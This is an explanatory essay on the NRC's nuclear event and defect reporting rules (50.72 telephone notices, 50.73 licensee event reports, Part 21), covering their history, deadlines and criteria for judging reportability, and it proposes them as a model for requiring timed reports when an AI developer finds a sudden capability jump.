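# Nuclear event and defect reporting rules as templates for timed reports of AI capability jumps

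## What the three nuclear reporting rules are and why they were written

Companies that run U.S. nuclear power plants, and their suppliers, must report certain events and defects to the federal government by fixed deadlines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, wrote the three rules that require these reports between 1977 and 1983 and has amended them several times since. AI governance faces a similar question about whom a developer must tell, how soon, and in how much detail, when it finds that an unreleased system has suddenly become much more capable.

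A capability jump is a gain in an AI system's abilities, found inside the company developing it, that is large or fast enough to matter for safety. Suppose a company tests each new version of a model on the same 50 exercises in breaking into computer networks. The March version completes two of them. The April version, which differs only in having had more training, completes 31. The company does not plan to sell the April version before the autumn, but its engineers are already using it to work on the company's own code and servers. Using an AI system inside the company that built it is called internal deployment, whether or not the company ever releases the system. A government that monitored only product launches would not learn about the April version for months.

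Several features of the nuclear rules make them a candidate model for reporting AI capability jumps. Deadlines depend on severity, so plant operators must report the most serious events by telephone within an hour and others within four or eight hours. The call covers what has happened and the state of the plant, while the full account of causes can wait for weeks, until engineers have had time to find them. The duty to report also applies to the firms that make the plant's parts, which may know of a fault before any operator does.

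### The three rules

A company that holds an NRC licence to operate a plant is called a licensee. The licence includes technical specifications, which are binding limits on what equipment must work and what operators must do when it doesn't. For instance, if one of two emergency diesel generators breaks down, the specifications typically let the plant run for a set time during repairs, then require a shutdown if the generator still doesn't work. Much of this equipment performs at least one of the four safety functions named in the reporting rules: shutting the reactor down and keeping it down, removing the heat that the fuel keeps producing after shutdown, controlling the release of radioactive material, and limiting the consequences of an accident. Suppliers sell licensees the pumps, valves and circuit breakers that perform these functions, along with designs, analyses and tests. These suppliers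 usually don't hold an NRC licence.

The telephone rule is section 50.72 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.72), titled *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code. It requires a licensee to report certain events to the NRC Headquarters Operations Center, normally over a dedicated telephone system. This report is called an event notification. A licensee that declares an emergency must call the NRC immediately after telling the state or local authorities, and no later than one hour after the declaration. Nonemergency events must be reported within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. For example, a licensee has four hours to report an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor, and eight to report a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working. According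 to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, the officer who answers the telephone needs to learn how much the event matters for safety, what condition the plant is in, and what could happen in the near term.

Section 50.73 requires the licensee to send the NRC a written licensee event report (LER) within 60 days of discovering an event. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires the LER to describe the event clearly enough for a reader who knows nuclear plants in general but not this one. The LER must also give the cause of each failure or human error, if known, and assess what the event meant for safety. It must describe planned corrections, refer to earlier similar events at the plant, and name someone the NRC can phone with questions. The lists of events in the two rules overlap only partly. For example, taking a radioactively contaminated person to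 an outside hospital requires a call but not, by itself, an LER, while running the plant in a way that its technical specifications prohibit usually requires an LER but not necessarily a call.

Part 21 of the same Title, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (eCFR, 1977), binds suppliers as well as licensees. It covers basic components, which are safety-related parts or services. A supplier that finds a deviation, meaning a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase document, must evaluate it. A valve made from the wrong grade of steel is one example. If the evaluation shows that a deviation in a delivered component could create a substantial safety hazard, the deviation is a defect, and a director or responsible officer must make sure that the NRC is notified. A substantial safety hazard is a loss of safety function that causes a major reduction in the protection of public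 health and safety. A supplier that cannot carry out the evaluation must inform the purchasers or affected licensees, who then do it. A licensee with an operating plant meets its Part 21 duty if it evaluates the problem and reports it appropriately under 50.72 or 50.73.

### From the 1974 Act to Three Mile Island

Part 21 is the oldest of the three rules. Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the law that created the NRC, placed a reporting duty on individuals. It covers any director or responsible officer of a firm that builds, owns, operates or supplies components for a licensed nuclear facility. They must notify the NRC immediately when they obtain information "reasonably indicating" a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, or a breach of the NRC's requirements relating to such a hazard. They are exempt only if they actually know that the NRC already has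 adequate information.

The NRC issued Part 21 in June 1977 to put this duty into practice. From January 1978, firms had to post the regulations, section 206 and their own reporting procedures in a conspicuous place on their premises. Purchase documents had to state when Part 21 applied, so that subcontractors would learn of the duty when they received an order. The current text in the eCFR also provides for a civil penalty against a director or officer who knowingly and consciously fails to give notice. The breadth of the coverage suggests the drafters worried that the first person to learn of a dangerous fault might work for a company that the NRC did not license and seldom saw.

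Section 206 and Part 21 did not give the NRC fast warning of an accident in progress. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. An engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned internally about this kind of accident, but the supplier had not reported it. The accident began at about 4:00 a.m. The NRC's regional office learned of it at about 7:45 a.m., and headquarters learned later.

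The agency's first remedy was to give every operating plant dedicated telephone lines, including one in the control room, according to NRC's *Notification of Significant Events* (1980). When plant staff lifted the receiver to report an event, a telephone rang at the Operations Center. The NRC's enforcement office also sent bulletins and letters asking each licensee to review its procedures. The office wanted a call within one hour after the reactor was no longer in "a controlled or expected condition of operation".

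The letters did not work well enough. They imposed no legal duty, so using the dedicated line to the NRC remained, in effect, voluntary. In several instances, licensees failed to report significant events immediately even after receiving the letters. The letters also did not describe in enough detail which events the NRC wanted to hear about at once.

### The one-hour rule of 1980

The NRC therefore wrote the first version of 50.72, which took effect on 29 February 1980. It skipped the usual public comment beforehand, citing the seriousness of the events and the failure of the letters, and invited comments afterwards. The rule listed twelve types of event and required a telephone call for any of them as soon as possible and in any case within one hour.

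Some of the twelve were plainly grave, including any event that set off the plant's emergency plan, the breach of a safety limit, a plant that was not in a controlled or expected condition, and sabotage or another threat to the plant. For these four, the licensee also had to keep the line open until the NRC allowed it to hang up. The licensee had to report shutdowns that the technical specifications required, human errors or faulty procedures that could by themselves defeat a safety function, and any activation of the plant's emergency safety systems. Other reportable events were any accidental or uncontrolled radioactive release, serious contamination of staff, incidents already reportable under the NRC's radiation rules, and strikes by operators or guards. A death or serious injury on site was reportable if the person had to go to an outside medical facility, even if radiation was not involved.

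Later in 1980 Congress strengthened the duty. It directed the NRC to add a condition to each power plant's licence requiring the licensee to notify the agency immediately of any accident that could release radioactive fission products above the normal limits. Breaching that condition could be grounds for revoking the licence.

### The rewrite of 1983

The 1980 rule made the duty to report binding and listed the events it covered, but the list was so broad that the NRC received calls it could not use. In August 1983, the director of the NRC's Office of Inspection and Enforcement sent Congress the notice of a revised rule, which gives examples (DeYoung, 1983). Licensees had to call when a worker with chest pains went to hospital, when the security computer failed for a few minutes, or when the reading on a vent's radiation monitor rose by a few per cent while levels remained 100,000 times below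 the permitted limit. Callers often could not say whether a call was legally required or a courtesy, which made it harder for the NRC to judge how seriously to take it.

The revised rule, in force from 1 January 1984, narrowed the list and required callers to identify the basis for the report. Non-emergency events that could grow into emergencies kept the one-hour deadline, while the rest got four hours. The NRC made the new limit no longer than four hours because the people involved would still remember the details clearly and would probably make the call themselves instead of leaving it to a later shift.

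The agency also considered a 15-minute limit for the three most serious classes of emergency, which appears in a draft among the papers for a February 1983 meeting of its internal review committee (Stello 1983, *CRGR Meeting Number 32 Agenda Modification*). According to DeYoung's notice, the final rule kept one hour as the shortest limit because the Commission did not want to interfere with operators during the first critical minutes of an accident.

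An earlier proposal would have required a call whenever a radioactive release led to the evacuation of a building. Ten of the twenty comment letters criticised this provision as unclear and counterproductive, since it might make staff reluctant to evacuate. The NRC agreed to change it and tied the duty to events that significantly hampered staff in keeping the plant safe. Fifteen of the twenty letters came from utilities that owned or operated plants, so most of the pressure for a narrower rule came from companies that would have to make the calls. Even so, the NRC's own examples of useless reports support much of what the utilities asked for.

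In July 1983, a month before this notice, the NRC had issued section 50.73, which created the LER system in its present form. Until then, each plant's technical specifications had their own definition of a "reportable occurrence". Section 50.73 replaced these with one national list, and the NRC used the same wording and thresholds in both rules wherever it could. The NRC wanted the written reports, unlike the calls, for engineering studies and for spotting trends across many plants, including the minor failures that tend to come before an accident. That work required comparable reports from every plant, which the old plant-by-plant definitions could not guarantee.

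### The amendments of 1992 and 2000

Later changes continued to remove reports of little value. NRC's recent *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* includes a short history of 50.72, which lists a September 1992 amendment under the title "Minor Modifications". The amendment ended the reporting of false activations in five systems of little safety importance, including the fuel building ventilation and the reactor water cleanup system.

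The amendments of October 2000 were more thorough. In NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), the agency matched each deadline to how soon it might itself need to act:

| Deadline | What the NRC might need to do |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Act immediately to protect public health and safety |
| 4 hours | Start part of its response plan, or answer heightened public concern |
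| 8 hours | Begin a special inspection or investigation within about a day |
| 60 days | Study the causes and look for patterns across plants |

The 60-day limit replaced a 30-day limit. Some root-cause investigations took longer than a month, so licensees had to amend reports they had already filed.

The NRC had first proposed only two deadlines for telephone reports, one hour and eight hours, and most commenters liked the simplicity. North Carolina asked it to keep a four-hour deadline for several kinds of event, including radioactive releases and matters on which the licensee planned a news release. The state pointed out that state officials, who advise on protecting the public, can have difficulty getting information from a plant during an incident unless a federal rule requires prompt reporting. The NRC kept the four-hour deadline for events involving a news release or notice to another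 government agency, and also applied it to unplanned disturbances such as emergency shutdowns.

Two other changes dealt with unclear or excessive criteria. The old rule required a report when "any engineered safety feature" came into operation, but plants classified their equipment differently. Several did not count their emergency diesel generators, which matter greatly to safety, while most did count minor ventilation systems. The NRC replaced the phrase with a list of named systems. It also stopped requiring reports of every condition outside the plant's design basis (the assumptions and limits to which engineers designed it), leaving only those serious enough to meet another criterion. Licensees or their associations wrote 26 of the 27 letters on this proposal. Most of them strongly opposed a criterion for reporting single causes that could disable equipment in several safety systems,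 but the NRC kept it in narrower form.

The four deadlines from 2000 were still in force in July 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations two months later.

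## The telephone notice within hours and the written report within sixty days

The deadlines the NRC adopted in 2000 took effect on 23 January 2001. When something goes wrong at a plant, the licensee's staff first have to decide whether it is an emergency. The plant's approved emergency plan gives the conditions for declaring each of four emergency classes. From least to most serious, these are the notification of unusual event, the alert, the site area emergency and the general emergency. After declaring any of them, the licensee must call the NRC within one hour, but must notify the state or local authorities first.

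For an alert or anything more serious, the licensee must also switch on a data link from the plant's computers to the NRC Operations Center within the same hour. According to the NRC's training manual, the link sends four kinds of reading in nearly real time: the state of the core and its coolant, conditions inside the containment building, how fast radioactivity is escaping, and the weather at the site, which affects where a release would drift. NRC staff therefore don't depend entirely on what a busy operator tells them by telephone.

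Sometimes staff discover only after an event has ended that it met the criteria for an emergency, because it was brief or someone misclassified it. In that case, the NRC accepts a call within one hour of the discovery instead of an emergency declaration.

### Nonemergency events

A licensee that has not declared an emergency may still have to report an event by telephone. The table lists all the telephone criteria in plain words, based on eCFR's text of 50.72, and shows which events also need an LER under 50.73.

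| Deadline for the call | What has happened | LER as well? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The licensee declared an emergency | Only if the event meets an LER criterion |
| 1 hour | Operators departed from the technical specifications under section 50.54(x) | Yes |
| 4 hours | Operators began a shutdown that the technical specifications require | Yes, if they complete the shutdown |
| 4 hours | Emergency cooling water entered the reactor's cooling system, or should have, because of a genuine signal | Usually |
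| 4 hours | The system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency operated while the reactor was running | Yes |
| 4 hours | The licensee plans a news release, or has told or will tell another government agency, about a matter of health, safety or the environment | Not by itself |
| 8 hours | The plant or its main safety barriers are in a seriously degraded condition | Yes |
| 8 hours | The plant is in a condition that its safety analysis does not cover and that makes it significantly less safe | Yes |
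| 8 hours | One of the safety systems named in the rule, such as the emergency diesel generators, started because of a genuine signal | Yes |
| 8 hours | Staff found a fault that could, at that moment, have prevented a safety function | Yes |
| 8 hours | A radioactively contaminated person had to go to an outside medical facility | Not by itself |
| 8 hours | The plant lost much of its ability to assess an emergency, communicate, or support a response outside the site | Not by itself |

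The only nonemergency event with a one-hour deadline is a departure from a licence condition or technical specification under section 50.54(x). That section allows operators to depart from these rules in an emergency when they must act at once to protect the public and can see no adequate action that the rules permit. For example, operators might connect pumps in a way the specifications forbid to keep water flowing to the core. The plant is then outside the limits the NRC approved, and the agency may need to act immediately.

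The deadlines in hours are maximums, because the licensee must call "as soon as practical" in every case. On 1 July 2026, an event at 10:23 a.m. reduced the South Texas plant's ability to assess an emergency, communicate or respond. The plant had eight hours to call. NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 06, 2026* (2026) records the call at 2:11 p.m. Eastern time (1:11 p.m. at the plant), less than three hours after the event.

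The rule excludes some events that would otherwise lead to many calls to the Operations Center. Operators don't have to call when a safety system starts as a planned part of a test. They also don't have to report a single broken component under the safety-function criterion if duplicate equipment in the same system was available to do the job. Most safety systems have such duplicates, so most individual failures don't lead to a call.

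When a system has no duplicate, one stuck valve can be enough to require a report. NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 31, 2025* (2025) includes a case from 12 November 2025. Staff had taken a plant's high-pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water into the reactor in an accident, out of service for a quarterly test. At 12:50 p.m. they tried to time a valve's movement, and it did not move. Another system that could supply cooling water was working, but the licensee still had to report the failure because the exemption covers only duplicates within the same system.

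### What happens on the call

The NRC's training manual describes how reporting usually works. Licensees normally make the shift manager, the senior person on duty, responsible for it. There are dedicated telephones in the control room and in the two centres from which staff would manage an emergency. If the dedicated system fails, the licensee must use an ordinary telephone or any other method that gets the report through. If the staff on shift are unsure whether an event meets a criterion, they generally call anyway. The licensee can retract the notification if it later decides the event was not reportable.

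The NRC wants the caller to be someone who understands the event. An optional worksheet lists the questions in their usual order so the caller can prepare answers. The caller must identify the emergency class or the deadline category that applies, and one call can cover several reporting criteria. In February 2026, for example, an electrical fault at one plant started an emergency diesel generator and disabled a system for spraying water onto the core. NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 13, 2026* (2026) shows that the licensee cited one criterion for the generator starting and another for the possible loss of a safety function.

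The NRC officer who answers has to judge independently whether the reactor is safe and likely to remain so, which often requires more information than the caller first offers. On 14 September 2025, operators at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas manually shut down Unit 2 after its main turbine's control system malfunctioned. The licensee reported the shutdown and the automatic start of the pumps that supply backup water to the steam generators. NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 14, 2025* (2025) separately lists what the officer learned by following the agency's guidance for such calls: Unit 1 was unaffected, all the control rods had gone fully into the core, and the cause of the malfunction was still unknown.

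The licensee could meet its duty without knowing the cause. The answers about Unit 1 and the control rods were enough for the NRC at that point, since they showed that the trouble had not spread and that the reactor had shut down properly. The NRC records these calls and keeps each recording for a month in case of an inquiry.

The licensee must keep reporting for as long as the event lasts. It must immediately report any further loss of safety, any change of emergency class, and the end of an emergency. It must also pass on the results of its assessments, whether its protective measures are working, and any information about plant behaviour that staff do not understand. If the NRC asks, the licensee must keep a line open continuously. The 1980 rule required an open line for only four types of event, but the NRC can now ask for one during any event that the licensee has reported by telephone.

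The duty to report behaviour that staff don't understand would matter for AI too. The developer whose model went from solving two hacking exercises to solving 31 would know the new score well before it knew the reason, so requiring an explanation before the first report would delay the warning.

### The written report

Most of the nonemergency events in the table need an LER within 60 days as well as a call, but eCFR's text of 50.73 also covers several kinds of event that do not require a call by themselves:

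- The plant ran in a way that its technical specifications prohibit.
- A single cause disabled equipment in more than one safety system, or disabled two supposedly independent parts of the same system.
- A fire, toxic gas, a storm or another hazard threatened the plant's safety or significantly hampered the staff who keep it safe.
- A release into the air or water outside the controlled area averaged more than 20 times the applicable concentration limit over an hour.

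The second item helps find hidden weaknesses. Suppose a contractor puts the wrong grease into the bearings of one pump in each of two safety systems, and both pumps seize during tests. Each system has a second pump that works, so neither has lost its safety function, and the licensee may not need to call the NRC. But the contractor could have made the same mistake on the other pumps, and the written report lets the NRC check other plants for the same grease. A related criterion covers single causes that could have prevented equipment in different systems from doing its job, except normal wear and connections that the approved design makes inevitable.

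The two rules also treat past faults differently. The safety-function criterion for telephone notices covers a fault that could have prevented the function "at the time of discovery", words the LER criterion omits. If an engineer reading old logs finds that a valve in the wrong position would have blocked emergency cooling for two days last winter, the licensee must file an LER even though someone has since corrected it. The licensee does not have to call under the telephone criterion, because the NRC could do nothing useful in the next eight hours. Both rules generally cover only events from the three years before discovery.

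The rule on technical specifications has exceptions for minor breaches. A licensee need not file an LER if the specification was purely administrative, or if the NRC had changed the specification before anyone discovered the breach. A late equipment test is also exempt if the equipment worked when staff tested it.

The rules also treat false starts of safety equipment differently. In an example from the NRC's manual, an emergency diesel generator's actuation is valid if it starts because the voltage on its circuit has dropped, but invalid if it starts because a relay broke while the voltage was normal. An invalid actuation requires no call within hours unless it shuts down a running reactor. Otherwise, the licensee can choose between an LER and a telephone call within 60 days. It need not report at all if staff had properly taken the system out of service, or if the system had already performed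 its function before the false signal arrived.

Besides the narrative, the causes, the planned corrections and the earlier similar events, an LER must give:

- the plant's condition beforehand, including any equipment already out of action that contributed;
- the dates and approximate times of what happened;
- how each failed component broke down, as far as the licensee knows;
- how staff discovered each failure, and the maker and model of each failed component;
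- how the safety systems responded, and how long any safety equipment stayed out of action;
- what other equipment could have done the same job, as part of the safety assessment.

The NRC estimates on the LER form that each report takes 80 hours of work. The rule requires causes only "if known", so the licensee can file on time while some are still unknown. The licensee states on the form whether it expects to send a supplement and by what date. The NRC can also demand more information in writing when an event is unusually complex or significant.

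### South Texas, June 2026

A shutdown at the South Texas plant shows how much a licensee may learn between the call and the LER, and how much the LER may still lack. On 17 June 2026, Unit 2 was running at full power. The timeline below comes from STP Nuclear Operating Company's *Licensee Event Report 2026-001-00* (2026) and counts times from the shutdown at 11:25 p.m.

| Time from shutdown | What happened |
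|---|---|
| 5 minutes before | Fire alarms sounded and sprinklers came on at a main transformer. An operator found no smoke or fire and shut off the water |
| 0 | Protective devices disconnected the main and auxiliary transformers, and the reactor shut down automatically |
| 1 minute | Two standby diesel generators started after the plant lost part of its outside power |
| 2 hours 13 minutes | The licensee completed its notification to the NRC |
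| 4 hours | The deadline for the notification passed |
| 4 hours 19 minutes | Low water in a steam generator set off the backup water supply again |
| 5 hours 26 minutes | Maintenance staff found a short circuit in the transformer's heat-sensing cable |
| 57 days | The licensee filed the LER |
| 99 days | A supplement on the cause was due |

The company notified the NRC under the four-hour criterion for an emergency shutdown of a running reactor. NukeWorker's *South Texas 2 trips offline, unscheduled outage underway* (2026), a forum thread that copied part of the notification, shows that the company provided the information by both phone and email. By the time of the call, the reactor had shut down, the diesel generators had started, and staff had restored power to several of the plant's circuits. The second demand for backup water had not yet happened. The operator's inspection suggested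 that the sprinklers had come on for no reason.

The damaged cable, discovered more than an hour after the deadline, complicated that account. This kind of cable short-circuits when it gets hot enough, and the company wrote that the finding indicated real heat or fire. Its engineers placed the heat at 11:20 p.m., when the alarms sounded. Yet elsewhere in the LER, the company called the sprinklers' operation spurious. The descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the company had not finished the investigation that might explain them.

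By day 57 the company could give the NRC a timeline to the minute and explain that the second demand for backup water came because operators had failed to control the water level in a steam generator. The company planned to train shift managers and senior operators in directing a crew during complicated events, and to review staffing patterns and overtime. It reported no release of radioactivity to the surroundings, no injuries and no damage to other safety equipment. It had replaced the damaged part of the cable and some degraded bushings, the insulated fittings that carry electrical conductors into a transformer.

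The LER still did not explain why the transformers had disconnected. It gave no cause for the shutdown and no details of the failed components, both of which the company promised in the supplement, due on 24 September. The NRC therefore received an LER within the 60-day limit, but without the finding that would matter most for preventing another shutdown.

The LER also listed two earlier shutdowns at the same unit as similar events. In one, on 21 November 2025, a main transformer had disconnected in the same way. According to NRC's *Event Notification Report for November 21, 2025* (2025), the licensee called 3 hours and 45 minutes after that shutdown, just inside the limit. In the other, in 2024, two of the unit's three emergency diesel generators had started. The company had filed a second version of its LER for each of these earlier shutdowns. Three events at one unit cannot show how often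 60 days is too short, but they show why companies should update their first written report. The requirement to list similar events is also useful, because an NRC engineer reading only the June report would learn that transformer trouble had shut the unit down seven months earlier.

### What the NRC does with the reports

After a call, the operations officer alerts others at the NRC, including a duty officer for the plant's region. According to the NRC's manual, the vast majority of calls do not lead the agency to activate its incident response programme. When it does, the agency's main task is to check that the licensee is giving state and local authorities sound advice on protecting the public. It can also help with technical analysis, and it keeps other federal agencies and the press informed.

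The NRC publishes event notifications on its website in dated reports. South Texas's call of 1 July 2026, for instance, appears in the report for 6 July. If a licensee changes or retracts a notification, the NRC can add the new text below the original, as it did after the February 2026 electrical fault. The NRC also publishes LERs, so state officials, journalists and engineers at other plants can compare a licensee's first report with its later account.

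Technical experts at headquarters review the LERs, using what they know about the risks at each plant. They may arrange an inspection through the regional office or warn other licensees about a problem that could affect them. The NRC's research office receives reports of a major deficiency in design or construction, serious damage to essential safety equipment, or a moderate release of or exposure to radioactive material, for inclusion in an annual report to Congress.

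The NRC also uses LERs to look for accident precursors, which are events that moved a plant measurably closer to a serious accident but did not lead to one. In its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, analysts enter the failures that happened into a mathematical model of the plant, then calculate the probability that further failures would have damaged the reactor core. If a fault lasted for some time, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage over that period. The basic threshold for a precursor is one in a million, and the threshold for a significant precursor is one in a thousand.

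Suppose a plant loses its outside power and all but one of its ways of cooling the core. If the remaining method fails once in every 10,000 times that operators need it, the probability of core damage is about one in 10,000. That is 100 times the threshold for a precursor, even if the remaining method works. Analysts need the LER's required description of the other available equipment to do this calculation.

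This method relies on models of how a plant can fail and on long records of how often pumps, valves and generators break down. AI regulators have no comparable model for converting a jump in a test score into a probability of serious harm. They could collect and compare reports in a standard form, but they could not yet rank them by risk as the NRC ranks reactor events.

### The new rule for future plants

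In April 2026 a separate set of regulations, Part 53, came into force for future commercial nuclear plants, including designs not cooled by ordinary water. Its telephone rule, section 53.1630 (eCFR, *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*), keeps the one-hour limit for declared emergencies and the one-, four- and eight-hour limits for other events. It also keeps the duty to report worsening conditions and the NRC's power to demand an open line.

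The lists of events in Part 53 are shorter and less tied to particular equipment than those in Part 50. Section 50.72 names safety systems found in existing water-cooled reactors, including the hydroelectric facilities that one plant, Oconee, uses instead of diesel generators. Section 53.1630 names no such systems and adds a four-hour criterion for any unplanned movement, change of state or chemical interaction involving a significant amount of radioactive material, which could apply to a reactor with molten fuel as well as to one with solid fuel rods. The drafters of an AI rule face a similar choice. Naming particular tests or model types would make the duty clear, but developers may soon stop using them. A rule that describes the effect that matters would stay applicable for longer, but would leave more room for argument about whether that effect had occurred.

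The new rule also loosens the requirement to use the dedicated telephone system. A licensee may send a four-hour or eight-hour report by another method if the report reaches the Operations Center in time and the licensee confirms that the NRC received it, so an unread message would not satisfy the rule. Licensees must still use the dedicated system for emergencies and the one-hour nonemergency event, unless the system is out of order. The most urgent reports therefore still begin with a conversation in which the NRC can ask questions.

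The NRC has proposed a similar choice of methods for existing plants. According to the NRC staff analysis, the proposal covers certain nonemergency notifications and leaves emergency reporting unchanged. The wider overhaul that gHale reported in September 2026 would also update the requirements for nonemergency events, and the public would have 30 days to comment after publication. In July, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 31 March 2027 as the expected date for the final rule on reactor licensing, decommissioning and operational oversight.

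## Deciding whether an event is serious enough and when the clock starts

To apply any of these deadlines, someone at the plant has to decide whether the event meets one of the criteria and when the clock started. The main guidance on both questions is NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (2013), usually called NUREG-1022, Revision 3. The NRC staff wrote it to set out readings of the two rules that they will accept, many of them through examples, but it is not law. They changed parts of it with supplements in 2014 and 2024.

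### Three kinds of criterion

Some criteria are bright lines, met whenever a specified event happens. Others are counterfactual tests, which depend on whether a fault could have stopped a safety system from working if the plant had needed it. A third group requires judgments of degree, based on words such as "significantly", "seriously" or "major". The table gives a pair of similar cases for each type, adapted from the 2013 guidelines.

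| Kind of criterion | Reportable | Not reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Bright line: an emergency shutdown of a running reactor | Two pumps stopped unexpectedly, and operators shut the reactor down by hand, as a written procedure required | Operators shut the reactor down by hand as a planned step in a normal shutdown |
| Counterfactual: a fault that "could have prevented" a safety function | A pump seized in a test because it contained the wrong lubricant, and so did the backup pump | One pump contained the wrong lubricant, but testing would have exposed the mistake before anyone serviced the other |
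| Degree: an unanalysed condition that "significantly degrades plant safety" | Missing fire barriers left duplicate sets of shutdown equipment without the required separation | One set lacked its fire-resistant wrapping, but another was properly separated in a different fire area |

Bright-line rules cause the least argument, though people can still dispute their exceptions. In the case of the two pumps, the licensee called the NRC and then retracted the notification, apparently because a written procedure had required the shutdown and the rule exempts preplanned actions. The NRC staff disagreed because operators had turned to that procedure only because the pumps failed, so the shutdown was not preplanned.

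Even a numerical limit needs a rule for calculating the number, or two engineers could get different answers from the same readings. The NRC's limit on radioactive releases applies to an average over one hour. For a 15-minute release, the NRC tells licensees to divide the figure by four. For a release lasting more than an hour, they must use the worst continuous 60 minutes.

The NRC staff interpret "could have prevented" as requiring a reasonable expectation that the safety function would have failed. This is narrower than the literal wording, which might cover almost any fault. They also tie the test to whether equipment is operable (able to do the job the safety rules assign to it), which plant staff already have to decide. A report is due if the equipment was inoperable when the technical specifications required it, because of an error, breakdown or defect, and no duplicate in the same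 system was operable. Equipment that is degraded but still operable does not count. Plant staff can therefore answer much of the hypothetical question by establishing the equipment's actual condition.

Deciding what one failure implies about the next is harder. In 1985 the NRC warned licensees about a plant where a control rod had stuck during a test. In further tests, three more rods would not go into the core and 11 hesitated before going in. The licensee treated each as a separate random failure and concluded that none was reportable. Later assessments found that oil had contaminated the plant's air system and was disabling the valves that release the rods. The NRC holds that several failures among duplicate parts are reason enough to expect a common cause that could defeat the safety function, even if nobody yet knows what it is. Otherwise a company could avoid a report by assessing related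 failures one at a time.

Judgments of degree leave the most room for dispute. A licensee must report a tornado if it posed an actual threat to the plant, but the NRC sets no threshold for the storm's size or its distance from the plant. For a snowstorm, the licensee must consider how much snow fell, how much it hampered staff, what extra help could have reached the site, and how long the conditions lasted.

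Some cases are still easy. At one plant, engineers had projected 6 to 12 failed fuel rods and found about 300, spread over 136 of the reactor's 157 fuel assemblies. At the other extreme, the Commission wrote in 1983 that it did not want reports of minor variations in a reading or problems with single pieces of equipment. Competent engineers can disagree in good faith about the cases in between.

### When an event counts as discovered

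The telephone deadlines normally run from when the event occurs, and the 60-day deadline for an LER runs from when the event is discovered. If an event is over before anyone notices it, the telephone deadline also runs from discovery.

Under the general rule on discovery, if a technician sees a problem on Monday and an engineer does not review it until the following week, the NRC counts the 60 days from Monday. A slow internal review therefore leaves the licensee less time to report. The licensee must still file a report on a reportable event if its staff have discussed it with the resident inspector, an NRC employee based at the plant, or if the NRC found the problem itself. Some plant staff had believed that either circumstance removed the need for a report.

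The criterion for news releases differs because it concerns a company decision. The four hours begin when someone with final authority approves a plan to tell the press or another government agency, or when the company tells them, whichever comes first.

It is harder to decide when the clock starts for a hidden design error. A technician may see something odd without being able to tell whether it is reportable, and engineers may need weeks to find out. The 2013 guidelines set no maximum time for this evaluation, but they require its pace to match the problem's importance for safety. The licensee must act, if necessary by reporting, once it can no longer reasonably expect the equipment to work or "significant doubts begin to arise". A report can therefore be due before the analysis is complete, but the licensee makes the first judgment about whether its doubts are significant.

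The NRC calls this kind of decision engineering judgment. It can be a documented analysis or the opinion of one technically qualified person, depending on how complex and serious the matter is. NRC staff consider it prudent to record who made the judgment, when and on what basis, but the rules don't require this. An inspector who later questions a decision not to report may therefore find no record of the reasoning.

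A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.9, requires a licensee to notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health and safety or for security, unless another rule already requires a report. When the NRC adopted the rule, it wrote that a licensee cannot escape it by "never 'finding' information to be significant". The steps a licensee took to evaluate the information can show that it considered the information significant.

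The reporting rules do not, however, require licensees to search for every possible problem. When licensees asked whether they had to begin design studies to look for ways one system might interfere with another, the NRC said no and told them to report what they found during routine work. This gap matters less at a nuclear plant than it might elsewhere, because the technical specifications separately require regular tests of safety equipment.

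The three-year limit on past events does not exclude a fault dating from a plant's construction if the fault lasted into that period. If staff discover that the plant was in a seriously degraded condition two years ago, they must make the eight-hour call and file an LER, even if the condition has ended. A past loss of a safety function requires only the LER. The three-year limit does not apply when a plant has exceeded one of its safety limits, because another regulation requires that report.

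### Doubtful cases and voluntary reports

Since 1983, the NRC's policy has been that a licensee in doubt about its engineering judgment should report. The NRC repeated this policy in its 2013 guidelines, which also make a mistaken report fairly easy to retract. The licensee can retract it by telephone but must give sound reasons. There is no fixed time limit, though NRC staff expect a retraction soon after the licensee's engineers or managers finish their review. A licensee that first judged equipment inoperable and later changed its mind should explain why the equipment was operable all along.

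The NRC keeps retracted notifications in its database, together with the retractions, but deletes cancelled LERs from the LER database. A researcher counting mistaken reports could therefore find the retracted calls but would miss the cancelled written reports.

Licensees may also report events that meet none of the criteria, and the NRC encourages this when an event might matter for safety or be relevant to other plants. The NRC responds according to the event's importance, however the licensee classified the report. If the event later proves reportable, the licensee can reclassify a voluntary call as a required one.

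### A worn bearing of unknown age

Suppose a safety system has two pumps, A and B. The technical specifications let the plant run for seven days with one pump inoperable, then allow eight hours to shut down. At 9 a.m. on 1 June, a technician doing maintenance on pump A finds a badly worn bearing, and an engineer concludes that the pump would not have run for long enough in an accident. Pump B works. Staff repair pump A by 4 June.

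The licensee does not have to call the NRC, because pump B could have done the job. Whether it must file an LER depends on how long pump A had been inoperable. A crew last worked on pump A on 2 May, and the pump passed a short test that day. The wear could have come from a mistake in fitting the bearing then, or from a later loss of oil.

The licensee could defensibly conclude that no report is due. When a scheduled test reveals a fault, the NRC tells licensees to assume that the fault arose at the time of the test unless there is "firm evidence" that it existed earlier. The NRC wanted to avoid reports of routine breakdowns that staff find and fix in time. Maintenance is not a scheduled test, but the licensee could apply the same reasoning. Because the evidence does not establish when the pump became inoperable, the licensee would count from 1 June, which puts the repair within the seven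 days.

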